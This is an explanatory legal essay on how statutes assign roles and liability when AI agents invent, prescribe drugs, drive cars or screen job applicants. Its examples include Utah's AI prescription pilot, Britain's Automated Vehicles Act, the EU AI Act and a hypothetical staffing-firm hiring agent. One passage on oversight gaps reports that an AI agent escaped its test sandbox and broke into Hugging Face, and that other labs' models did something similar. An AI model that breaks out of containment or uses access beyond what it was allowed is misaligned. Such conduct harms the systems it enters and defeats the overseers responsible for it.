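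Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a coating that resists salt water. The agent designs 300 candidates, simulates them and recommends one that works. The chemist had a goal but arguably no definite idea of the coating until the agent supplied it. She probably can't get a patent if she discloses this, but if she names herself as the inventor, the patent office will normally take her word for it.

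An applicant who falsely claims to be the inventor takes a risk, because a court can invalidate a patent that names the wrong inventor, and lying to the patent office is a crime. However, the person most likely to challenge her is a competitor she sues years later, who would need the agent's logs to prove that it did the inventing. The work-product rule would not usually protect those logs, since she didn't create them for a lawsuit, but she may have deleted them by then. Thaler lost because he said openly that an AI had done the inventing, and the rule that inventors must be human is much harder to enforce against applicants who hide this.

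Copyright law is less strict because it can protect part of a work. In 2023 the Copyright Office kept protection for the text and page arrangement of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not for the individual images, which its author had made with an AI image generator. In a January 2025 report, the office concluded that prompts alone do not currently give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Applicants must disclose AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. But copyright arises without an application, so many people who claim it never have to tell an official how they made the work.

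Leaving the role of inventor empty does much less damage than leaving the role of driver empty, because an inventor mainly gains a right to exclude competitors. If nobody is the legal inventor, the chemist's company loses a monopoly and everyone else can use the coating, provided the company publishes it. The vendor's responsibility for a dangerous coating would not depend on who invented it.

### Software as a "practitioner"

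A prescriber decides whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, so this role does carry duties to others. Under federal law, a pharmacy can supply most medicines only if a "practitioner licensed by law" to administer them has prescribed them. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill from Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would extend that phrase to AI and machine learning technology on two conditions. A state must have authorised the technology by statute to prescribe the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must have approved, cleared or authorised the technology.

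Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee. It has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Schweikert had proposed the same change in 2023.

The bill would make the software itself a prescriber, but only for one subsection of the food and drug law. A pharmacy could fill the software's prescription without breaking that subsection. The bill does not specify who must pay if the software prescribes a drug that harms the patient.

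In a malpractice case against a human prescriber, the court considers whether a reasonably careful clinician would have done the same. A patient couldn't bring that claim against software and would have to sue the vendor, or a clinic that chose to rely on the software. The bill's FDA condition could make such a suit harder. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims about a medical device's safety. Most medical software reaches the market through a less demanding FDA process that generally leaves those claims open, but the bill accepts either route.

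The bill would also change discipline. A medical board can suspend a doctor or restrict what the doctor prescribes, but software would have no licence to suspend. Regulators would have to act against the product instead, for example through an FDA recall or a change in state law.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, for AI prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents it as the first state-approved programme to let AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals. The state's AI office runs the pilot through a regulatory mitigation agreement, which relaxes certain rules for one company under agreed conditions.

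In a Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI agent can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). It can renew only a drug that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The agent checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons not to renew. The pilot excludes high-risk drugs, and uncertain cases go to a human clinician (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026).

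These limits make the agent's job much narrower than a doctor's, since it doesn't diagnose anyone or choose a new treatment. But a renewal can still be a mistake if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated or another doctor has added a drug that interacts with the one being renewed.

In May, the state published results for the program's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So doctors disagreed with a recommendation to renew in six or seven of every 100 cases.

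We can't tell whether that agreement rate is bad without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same patients. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has begun an independent review, which should be more informative, especially if it separates harmless disagreements from dangerous ones.

Doctors were still reviewing the agent's work when those results came out, although many descriptions of the pilot call it autonomous. While they do, responsibility is assigned in a fairly ordinary way. A doctor who approves a bad renewal can face a malpractice claim and a complaint to the licensing board. The doctor may become a moral crumple zone, approving recommendations too quickly to catch the bad ones and taking the blame for the agent's mistakes, but at least someone with a licence has to look at each one.

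Once that review stops, no licensed human decides on a routine renewal. A harmed patient would probably have to show that Doctronic was careless or that its software was defective. Doctronic said at launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI. That should help a patient collect damages, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care applies to the company.

One likely dispute is over how much the agent should know about the patient. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record held by the patient's in-person provider. The office weighed the benefits of access against the information that clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is sensible, and a court would probably make a similar one. But missing information may be more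 dangerous when software renews the prescription, because a doctor can notice that a patient looks unwell and the software never sees the patient.

Professional discipline is the weaker part of the arrangement. Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about the pilot in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing felt blindsided, even though their board and the AI office are in the same state department.

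The board can act against a doctor who works for Doctronic, but it can't suspend the software's medical licence because the software doesn't have one. The AI office can change the terms of the agreement or end it. Like California's power over robotaxi permits, that power is useful against a pattern of errors but much less useful against one bad prescription renewal.

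## Laws that assign the roles together

Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions before officials had worked out how anyone could discipline it. A legislature can avoid this problem by assigning all the roles in one law, including who answers for the machine's behaviour, who supervises it and what its user still has to do. Britain has done this for automated vehicles, and the European Union has done it for AI systems in general. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission has written a similar law for automated cars that states can adopt. These laws assign every role to a company or a person, and none to software.

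### Britain's three roles

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally with nobody watching the road. Each such vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. According to the law firm CMS's briefing, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this will usually be the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. The company must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard for authorisation, so an update that made the software drive dangerously would put the company in breach.

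If the car runs a red light, the government can order the company to fix the problem, order it to make amends to the people affected, or fine it, but the company doesn't get a driver's ticket. According to CMS, the minister can issue notices when a company has broken a requirement and road users have suffered loss, damage or even "inconvenience". Britain will therefore have the smaller penalties that California lacks for incidents like the San Bruno U-turn. For serious problems, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

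The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers and the person a company nominates to answer for its information can be personally liable, so an executive could be prosecuted in Britain over a false report like Cruise's.

The second role belongs to the person in the driving seat. Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person is the "user-in-charge" if an authorised self-driving feature is on and they are in the vehicle, able to take control but not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. The law firm HFW traces this rule to a joint report by the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, which wanted to move accountability from the person in the seat to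 whoever controls the driving system.

In other respects the user-in-charge is still liable as a driver. They must have insurance, make sure children wear seat belts, and stay sober enough to take over. If they don't, they face the same penalties as any other motorist.

The user also loses the immunity during a journey, and becomes responsible for the driving again, if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. This is still much fairer than Rafaela Vasquez's job in Uber's test car, because a user-in-charge can read a book until the car asks them to take over. How fair it is in practice will depend on how much time the car gives them.

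Some vehicles will carry no one who can take over. A licensed operator must oversee these journeys, detecting and responding to problems such as breakdowns. An operator that fails to do so can face notices and fines, and it needs its licence to stay in business. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) explains that the same company can be both the self-driving entity and the operator, or two companies can split the roles. Splitting them could cause disputes. If a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes, the operator might blame the software for stopping, and the developer might blame the operator for not moving the car. Both could be right, and the government can take action against both, but each would have a reason to withhold evidence that helped the other.

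### How the insurer pays first

The 2024 Act mainly concerns safety regulation and criminal liability. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for deaths, injuries and damage to other people's property.

In Britain, the cyclist hit by a family's driverless car would claim from the family's insurer. He would only have to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, not that the software was defective. The insurer could then recover the money from anyone who was legally at fault, such as the self-driving entity. The cyclist would already have been paid by the time the difficult argument about the software took place, and that argument would be between two companies that can afford engineers.

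The rule also covers people inside the car, including the person in the driving seat. But that person gets nothing if the accident was entirely due to their own carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it shouldn't have. The insurer can limit what it pays an owner who tampered with the software or failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. It must still pay the cyclist, but it can then try to recover that money from the owner.

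This arrangement protects victims better than it disciplines vendors. An insurer may decide that a £4,000 claim isn't worth a dispute with a car company over its code, and motorists would then pay for software errors through their premiums. But an insurer with thousands of similar claims has more reason to pursue the vendor, and can see patterns that no single victim could.

The cyclist might also struggle to show who was driving. If the person in the seat grabbed the wheel two seconds before the collision, only the car's records may show when the software stopped driving. The 2024 Act helps by letting the government require companies to collect and share information.

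### Waiting for 2027

Most of this does not yet apply to anyone on a British road. The 2018 insurance rule has been in force since 2021, but it covers only vehicles the government has recognised as self-driving, and there were none when Parliament passed the 2024 Act. According to the government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, published in February 2025, the new system should be in place in 2027.

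Much of the Act's detail has yet to be set out in regulations. Many of its provisions were not in force when the government began collecting evidence on the regulations in December 2025, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. The government stopped collecting evidence on 5 March 2026. The safety principles, which will guide authorisation decisions, were still a draft in September, when the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK supported the draft, which covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users.

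Taxi and bus services come under a separate permit system, which also requires the consent of local bodies. Much of the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers the criteria for giving that consent, from congestion to access for emergency services. A robotaxi company will therefore need approval from more than one authority, even under a law that assigns the main roles together.

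### A company that declares itself the driver

When Britain's government authorises a vehicle, it decides which company is responsible. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019), a company volunteers by declaring to a state agency that it is an "automated-driving provider" and designating the vehicles for which it accepts the role. It is then legally the exclusive driver of those vehicles whenever they drive themselves.

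Companies seldom volunteer for a role in which they receive traffic tickets, so the drafters made vehicle registration depend on a provider accepting it. An owner cannot register an automated vehicle unless a provider has designated it, and cannot use it on public roads without registration. A manufacturer that refused the role would have trouble selling its cars. Newly Possible's *Model State Automated Driving Law* uses a similar method, in which the provider gives a warranty, for registration, about the vehicle's automated operation.

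To qualify, a company must have played a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, have sent NHTSA a safety assessment of one, or be registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer of vehicles or equipment. The company then states, under penalty of perjury, that it can carry out the role and that "sufficient evidence" shows its vehicles can obey the rules of the road.

The agency may accept the declaration without seeing that evidence, but it can investigate at any time, and the company must pay for the investigation and prove its statements were true. The agency can also withdraw its recognition. This is less demanding than a British authorisation, but a company that has signed the declaration can't later say it only supplied a general-purpose tool.

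A company may declare itself responsible without having the money to meet its liabilities. The drafters expected that providers might include insurers, suppliers or "an affiliated firm", so a large carmaker could presumably give the role to a small subsidiary. The state agency could refuse to recognise the subsidiary, but the act sets no minimum for a provider's assets. Britain, by contrast, requires a self-driving entity to be in good financial standing.

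A provider must take reasonable steps to obey traffic law and is responsible for any violation, even if it took those steps. It also takes on all of a human driver's duties under the rules of the road. The drafters considered the British idea of leaving some duties, such as children's seat belts, with a user-in-charge. They called it "thoughtful" but feared that it would blur the line between the human's duties and the company's. Their solution is simpler, but it could make a software company responsible when a father doesn't fasten his child's seat belt. The company's best defence would be to prevent the car from moving until the belt is fastened.

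The drafters also kept the provider as the driver when its software fails, until a human deliberately takes over. The provider therefore can't escape the role by arguing that its system had stopped working. If a passenger grabs the wheel to avoid a crash that the software was about to cause, the official comment suggests that a court may treat the provider as the driver until the danger has passed, so the passenger shouldn't be blamed for an accident merely because they touched the wheel last.

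The act leaves claims under other laws intact, so each state's rules on negligence and product liability would still determine who compensates an injured cyclist.

### What happens at the state line

If two states have both adopted the act, each recognises the other's providers, and the company remains the driver when the car crosses the border. This protection does not apply if only one state has adopted the act. A car from a state without the act has no provider in either state, and the state it enters must use its general definition of "driver". The official comment warns that police might then take action against an occupant, the owner or the manufacturer.

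The Transportation Policy Research Center explains that the same thing happens in the other direction. On a single trip in the same car, a family could leave home with a company as the legal driver and cross a bridge into a state where the legal driver might be the mother in the front seat.

No state appears to have enacted the whole act in the seven years since the Uniform Law Commission approved it. The Commission still lists it among its *Current Acts*, and Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, say it has been "particularly influential" in shaping state laws, although states have adopted its provisions unevenly. Borrowing the act's definitions does little to help across state borders, because the rule on recognising other states' providers works only if those states have substantially similar laws.

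Washington State considered a bill that used the provider's declaration. In its comments, the Washington State Autonomous Vehicle Work Group praised the bill's general framework but found that it lacked many details important for safety, and saw no urgent need to regulate deployment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, liked most of the uniform act but objected in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* that the three qualifications unnecessarily limit who can own and manage a fleet.

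Rewriting every affected law separately would be a huge job. The Regulatory Review's *State Laws Neglect the Needs of Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports that law professors William Hubbard and Colin Starger examined 70,000 Maryland laws and found 303 that needed reform for automated vehicles and another 539 that needed revision because they use the words "driver" or "operator". Their national estimate of at least 42,100 laws is rough, since it is Maryland's 842 multiplied by 50.

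A new definition of "driver" could fix many of these laws at once, which is the main attraction of the uniform act, but it can't fix all of them. For example, Maryland requires school bus drivers to pass medical examinations, and if a company is the driver, it's unclear what to examine. Hubbard and Starger want federal officials to draft best practices and pay states to adopt them. That approach might succeed even though a model law without funding has not.

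### One AI agent under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers AI systems in many fields. Its main roles are the provider, which develops an AI system or has one developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses a system under its authority for professional purposes. The Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the European Commission addresses whether it covers agents in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The law firm ECIJA's summary, *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), explains that agents can count as AI systems because they typically combine a general-purpose model with an interface.

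Suppose a Dutch company uses an American AI developer's language model to build an agent that screens job applicants, then sells the agent to a hospital in Lyon. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that such an agent creates "two distinct regulatory objects", the model and the system built on it. The American developer is the provider of the model, the Dutch company is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer.

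The Act classifies hiring as a high-risk use, so the Dutch company must manage the risks, document how the agent works, test it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch for problems and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The American developer's duties concern the model and include giving the Dutch company enough technical information to understand what the model can and can't do. Each can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though EU countries can set different rules for public bodies such as a state hospital.

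The Dutch company has its duties because it put the product on the market, so nobody has to ask whether it is the hospital's legal agent, as Judge Lin had to ask about Workday. However, the AI Act gives a rejected applicant no right to damages from the company, so she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

These roles already exist, but their heaviest duties don't yet apply. The European Commission (2026) says most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities also gained enforcement powers. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, under a deal agreed in principle in May.

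The transparency duties came sooner. If the agent interviews applicants by chat, the Dutch company must design it so that the applicants know they are dealing with AI. The Commission approved the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) in July, and its announcement mentioned AI agents as well as chatbots.

If the Dutch company uses the agent to hire its own staff, it is both the provider and the deployer. A company that only pays someone else who uses AI may have neither role. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU’s final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* gives the example of a business that commissions an advert but doesn't control how the agency uses AI, and so is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a hospital that left recruitment entirely to an agency might not be a deployer either, although it would still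 employ the people the software selected.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Under article 25, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the screening agent, substantially modifies the agent, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk.

The third is the easiest to do by accident. The hospital might buy a general office agent to summarise documents and arrange meetings. If a manager then tells it to read 600 applications and pick the best 20, the hospital arguably takes on a provider's duties, including producing technical documentation for software it didn't write and a model it can't inspect. The law has then assigned the role to an organisation that probably can't perform it, which is a form of oversight gap.

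The original vendor must normally provide information and technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over the documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore protect itself with a sentence in its terms. That is reasonable for a small company whose product someone has misused, but much less so for a vendor that knows thousands of customers are using its office agent to hire people.

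A separate threshold applies to changing the underlying model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Dutch company is unlikely to come close to that by adjusting a large model to read CVs.

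### Controllers and processors

The agent also handles applicants' personal data, for which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a different set of roles. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Being a provider or deployer under the AI Act doesn't determine either role.

The hospital is the controller when it screens applicants, because it decided to recruit and chose to use the agent. If the Dutch company runs the agent on its own servers for the hospital, it is a processor. The American developer is probably another processor further down the chain if it receives the applications only to generate the agent's answers. But if the hospital runs everything on its own computers, the Dutch company may never see an application. It would then have no data protection role in the screening, although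 it would still be the provider of the system.

The roles can also change with the use of the data. If the Dutch company keeps the CVs to train its next product, it has chosen its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It needs a legal basis for the training, and applicants can bring claims directly against it. Calling the company a processor in a contract doesn't prevent this, because the role depends on who actually makes the decisions.

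AI agents make that test harder to apply. Suppose the agent looks up applicants on social media without being asked. The agent can't be a controller, because the GDPR gives that role only to people and organisations. A regulator would probably start with the hospital, which chose to let an agent do its screening. But if the Dutch company had designed the agent to search widely and hadn't told the hospital, the company would have made an important decision about which data to collect. It could then be a controller too, even though the hospital still made the hiring decisions.

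### Gaps that remain at the edges

These laws close the most obvious gap by making someone responsible for the machine's ordinary behaviour before anything goes wrong. The remaining problems mostly arise where one role ends and another begins, such as when a car signals its user to take over or a hospital gives an office agent a new job. A legislature can anticipate many of these problems.

If a provider goes bankrupt and dissolves, its cars lose their designation under the uniform act. The state can then revoke their registration but temporarily allow humans to drive them. An owner whose car has no steering wheel can't use it unless another provider adopts it. Britain's Act includes a procedure for varying, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation when the self-driving entity no longer exists. Both laws can keep unsupervised cars off the road, but neither requires another company to take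 over the updates.

Other gaps come from the wording. Under the uniform act, an automated vehicle "must be properly maintained", but the act does not specify who must maintain it. The drafters acknowledged this in their comment and noted that officials could still take the vehicle off the road or cite its driver or operator. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a shopper who sends an AI agent to buy a blender has no duty under the Act to supervise it. The exclusion is sensible for such a purchase, but it also covers someone who lets an agent manage their elderly father's savings as a favour.

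Britain's scheme covers the most, mainly because it ties the roles to compulsory insurance. A victim can be paid while the government and the companies are still arguing about whose duty it was. The EU and uniform acts are much more detailed on who has duties of conduct than on who must compensate victims.

### Writing the roles before the technology settles

Critics can argue that such laws fix the roles too early. Nobody knows whether people will own driverless cars or only hire them, or whether businesses will buy finished AI agents or assemble their own. A law written around the companies that exist now could assign duties to the wrong ones as the market changes.

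The EU's experience gives this objection some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators had to add separate duties for their providers after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission is now using guidance to explain how the AI Act applies to agents. The Act's categories still depend heavily on a product's intended purpose, which fits a CV scanner much better than an agent that can do almost any office job.

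The uniform act's drafters dealt well with uncertainty about what form automated driving might take. They listed many possibilities and concluded that it would be unproductive to write a law for a single vision of driverless cars, so they defined the provider mainly by its willingness to accept the role. The provider could be a manufacturer, a fleet operator or a kind of company that doesn't exist yet. The act's three qualifications still restrict who can be a provider, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute complained, but a state could widen them without changing who is responsible once a company has signed up.

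Britain put the roles in the Act and left much of the detail to regulations. Ministers can use regulations to change or clarify how older traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge. Relying on regulations makes mistakes easier to correct, but it is also one reason the Act, passed in May 2024, will not be fully working until 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, companies know which roles they will hold but not everything those roles will require.

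## Whether piecemeal roles help or harm accountability

Britain and the EU decide in advance which company is accountable for a machine. In the United States, a business that uses an AI agent may have one role under one statute and a different role, or none, under another. A single morning of recruiting can show how these roles combine.

Suppose a staffing firm in Sacramento has to find 20 warehouse workers for a logistics company. It rents an AI agent that works through a browser on the firm's computer and gets its instructions from a model on the vendor's servers, as Comet does. The agent logs in to a job site with the firm's account and clicks to accept the site's new terms, which ban automated tools. Nobody at the firm reads the terms. The agent then downloads 600 CVs, ranks the applicants, sends the top 40 to a recruiter at the firm and emails a rejection to the other 560.

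| Act | Role | Likely holder | Sanction | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Whoever "accesses" the computer | The staffing firm, as the user | Mainly a civil suit, if the site loses at least $5,000 | Whether the site's ban makes the access unauthorised, and who enters if the browser runs on the vendor's servers |
| Accepting the terms | Party to a contract, through an "electronic agent" | The staffing firm | Damages or a closed account | Whether the terms bind the firm if it had told the agent to accept nothing |
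| Ranking applicants | Employment agency, or the agency's legal agent | The staffing firm, and perhaps the vendor | A court order to change the practice | Whether the vendor is a legal agent or only supplies a tool |
| Rejecting 560 people | Employment agency or employer | The staffing firm, and probably the logistics company | Back pay, plus damages for intentional discrimination | How far the company answers for applicants it never saw |

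The software itself holds a role in only one row, as an "electronic agent" when it accepts the terms, and that role carries no duties. *Mobley* concerned an employer's agent, but Title VII and the age discrimination statute also define an employment agency to include its agents, so an applicant could try the same theory against this vendor.

The agent has also accepted a term on the firm's behalf while breaking it. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) writes that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". That is roughly right about the hacking statute, but the job site has a contract with the firm. Under UETA, the model law on electronic transactions, the firm can't object that no human agreed to it. Contract law may therefore give websites more power over AI agents than the law against hacking does.

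The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity might not cover every version of this agent either. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's observation that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. If the staffing firm left its agent to search the site every night without a new request, a later court could decide that this reasoning does not apply.

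### Records, reports and a way to stop the agent

Suppose a 58-year-old applicant suspects that the agent marked her down for her age. She needs a record of what it did, and the hacking statute doesn't require anyone to keep one. UETA lets people store a record electronically when another law requires them to keep it, but it doesn't require logs of an agent's actions. Federal hiring rules, however, generally require employers to keep job applications and related records for a year, and the age discrimination rules also cover employment agencies. California's retention period is four years, and since October 2025 its rule has also covered data from automated decision systems.

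The Sacramento firm would therefore have to keep the CVs and the scores it received. The vendor may hold more useful evidence, such as the instructions its servers sent and the model version that produced the scores. Whether California's rule covers that evidence may depend on whether the vendor is the firm's legal agent, which is one of the things the applicant needs the evidence to prove. Once she sues, the vendor has to preserve what it has, but it may already have deleted the logs.

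If the firm discovers that its agent has rejected every applicant over 50, none of these statutes requires it to tell the applicants or a regulator. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has to report certain crashes to NHTSA. California and New York have also passed laws on the most advanced AI models. Both laws refer to models engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it (Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*), but an unfair rejection is none of these crimes.

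The statutes don't require anyone to be able to stop the agent, either. The firm can close the browser, and the job site can block the account. Only the vendor can withdraw a faulty model from every customer at once, and these laws don't require it to build a quick way to do so. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require designers of hiring systems to ensure that a human overseer can interrupt the systems.

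### Four kinds of oversight gap

American law forbids breaking into other people's computers, but in July 2026 AI agents did so without anyone clearly committing the offence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent found an unknown flaw during a test, escaped from its sandbox (a closed test environment), and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had done something similar. Some of their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but because of a configuration error they were real.

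Legal commentators doubt that either company violated the hacking statute, because it requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris under the same statute for a worm that spread much further than he meant it to, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. The July incidents are an example of a duty with no holder, because no one appears to qualify as the intruder, though the victims could still sue for negligence.

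The staffing firm illustrates a different gap. It holds a role in every row of the table but has no access to the vendor's model, so it cannot inspect or change the system. Brensing describes this sort of responsibility as increasingly formal, because it is separated from the power to decide, and concludes that advanced AI systems need their own legal category. That doesn't follow here, because the vendor decides how the model scores people and is already a legal person. A legislature could give the vendor the role. Texas did something similar in 2017 when it made the owner of the driving system, rather than the owner of the car, responsible for traffic violations.

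Some roles have a capable holder but no effective sanction. California's notices to robotaxi companies, for example, carry no fine. In the hiring example, 600 people applied for 20 jobs, so an average applicant had one chance in 30. A court might reduce any back pay to reflect those odds, and few lawyers would take the case unless hundreds of other applicants joined it.

The last kind of gap appears when two authorities each cover half the task. NHTSA regulates the car and the states license drivers, so for years neither examined how well the software drives. A similar gap could appear in recruiting if the agent downloads only the first two pages of each CV and misses any forklift licence listed on page three. This would hurt older applicants more, because their CVs tend to be longer. The job site can see the downloads but not the rankings. A civil rights agency can demand the rankings but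 may never find the cause, because it has no reason to look at the downloads.

Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* warns that such errors grow when several AI agents share a job. A second agent treats the first one's mistake as fact, and a third may act on it irreversibly before any human has reviewed the whole chain. If one agent had read the CVs and another had ranked them, the ranking agent would have had no indication that a page was missing.

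### Too many role holders

Piecemeal assignment can also produce several role holders for one harm. NHTSA and federal prosecutors both penalised Cruise for its incomplete accounts of the 2023 crash. Mukherjee and Chang add that the California Public Utilities Commission approved a further $112,500 penalty for incomplete disclosures. Each authority was enforcing its own rules, so the penalties were not simply three punishments for one offence. They totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors.

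In a housing discrimination case, rental applicants sued both SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, and a landlord that used its scores. They alleged that the scores gave too much weight to credit history and too little to the guaranteed income from housing vouchers, and so disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants. The court let the federal housing discrimination claims proceed against both companies, as Mukherjee and Chang explain. SafeRent later settled and agreed to restrict its use of the scores for voucher holders for five years.

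Having too many role holders is a much smaller problem than having too few. A victim with two defendants has a better chance of payment, and a court can divide the damages between them. The main danger of having two is that each company leaves the testing to the other. The SafeRent case suggests a reasonable answer, which is to hold the vendor responsible for the tool's design and the landlord responsible for choosing to use it.

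### The case for separate roles

A single rule for everything an AI agent does would be simpler but would fit some laws badly. If vendors were always responsible, the vendor in Sacramento might face a hacking charge because a customer sent its agent to the wrong website. Under a rule that always blamed users, a vendor whose model discriminated at 500 firms could leave all 500 to defend themselves. Congress wrote the hacking statute to punish intruders and the employment statutes to reach those who control access to jobs, so it makes sense that they may hold different companies responsible.

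Mistakes in separate roles are also easier to contain. In 2025, Texas switched the role of operator from the owner of the driving system to the system itself without having to rewrite its law on contracts or wages. NHTSA withdrew part of its letter to Google after less than five years, and Utah's liability rules for driverless cars expire in 2030 unless legislators renew them. A general statute on the legal status of AI would be much harder to revise because so many other laws would rely on it.

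None of these decisions required settling what AI is. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues develop a theory that supports this approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle, and they would assign each obligation in it separately, wherever doing so solves a practical problem. They model this on Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that someone can have a right to use land without a right to sell it. Similarly, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote.

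The main example is maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself because its owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. If the owner doesn't come to court, a judge can have the ship seized and sold. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River a very different set of rights and duties in 2017. The river's legal personhood mainly expresses what people owe to it, because in Māori thought the river has already done its part by sustaining people for generations.

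Lawsuits against ships are a less helpful precedent for software than they seem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that a lawsuit against a thing is really about the people who have an interest in it. Seizing a ship works because the owner loses something valuable. Seizing one copy of an AI agent may not deprive anyone of anything valuable, since the owner can start another copy the same day.

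Leibo and colleagues also want every bundle to have an address, a stable name by which people can identify the agent and sanction it. American statutes have divided up the obligations without providing that address. The job site in Sacramento, for example, can identify only a customer's account. Cars already had number plates, which is one reason driving law has worked better than hiring law.

### The case against

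Ning and Ding blame this patchwork on the law's two old categories, tool and person. They would grade AI systems by how deeply they engage in computing, the physical world, social life and thinking, and give each grade its own rules. This might help a regulator decide how strict to be with a care robot, but even a correct grade for the staffing firm's agent might not tell a court whether the firm or the vendor should pay.

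A more practical complaint is that separate roles let a company describe the same software differently in different disputes. The staffing firm could tell the job site that the agent is only its browser, so its account's permission covers everything the agent does, and then tell a rejected applicant that the vendor's system made the decision. American courts can stop a party that won with one position from later taking the opposite one, but only if the two clearly conflict. The firm's positions might not, because the software could be its tool under the hacking statute while the vendor is its legal agent in hiring.

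Some companies have come close to this. Perplexity has likened its Assistant both to Safari's autofill and to a human shopper, and Tesla described Autopilot more modestly in court than it had to the public. Each pair of descriptions is in tension, but a company telling one court that its software was a tool and another that it was an independent agent would be much stronger evidence of abuse.

Legal fixes are also slow. NHTSA has spent more than a decade on the word "driver" in a single set of standards, and California's police only got a way to record driverless cars' moving violations this year. AI agents can do a lot of damage in the meantime. At 560 rejections every working day, the staffing firm's agent would reject more than 100,000 people in under a year.

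The most serious harm is to people who can't work out whom to sue. The rejection email may mention only the logistics company, and the applicant has probably never heard of the vendor. She normally has 180 days to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or 300 where a state agency also handles such claims. She usually can't sue a company that her charge didn't name, so she could lose her claim against the vendor before she learns that the vendor exists.

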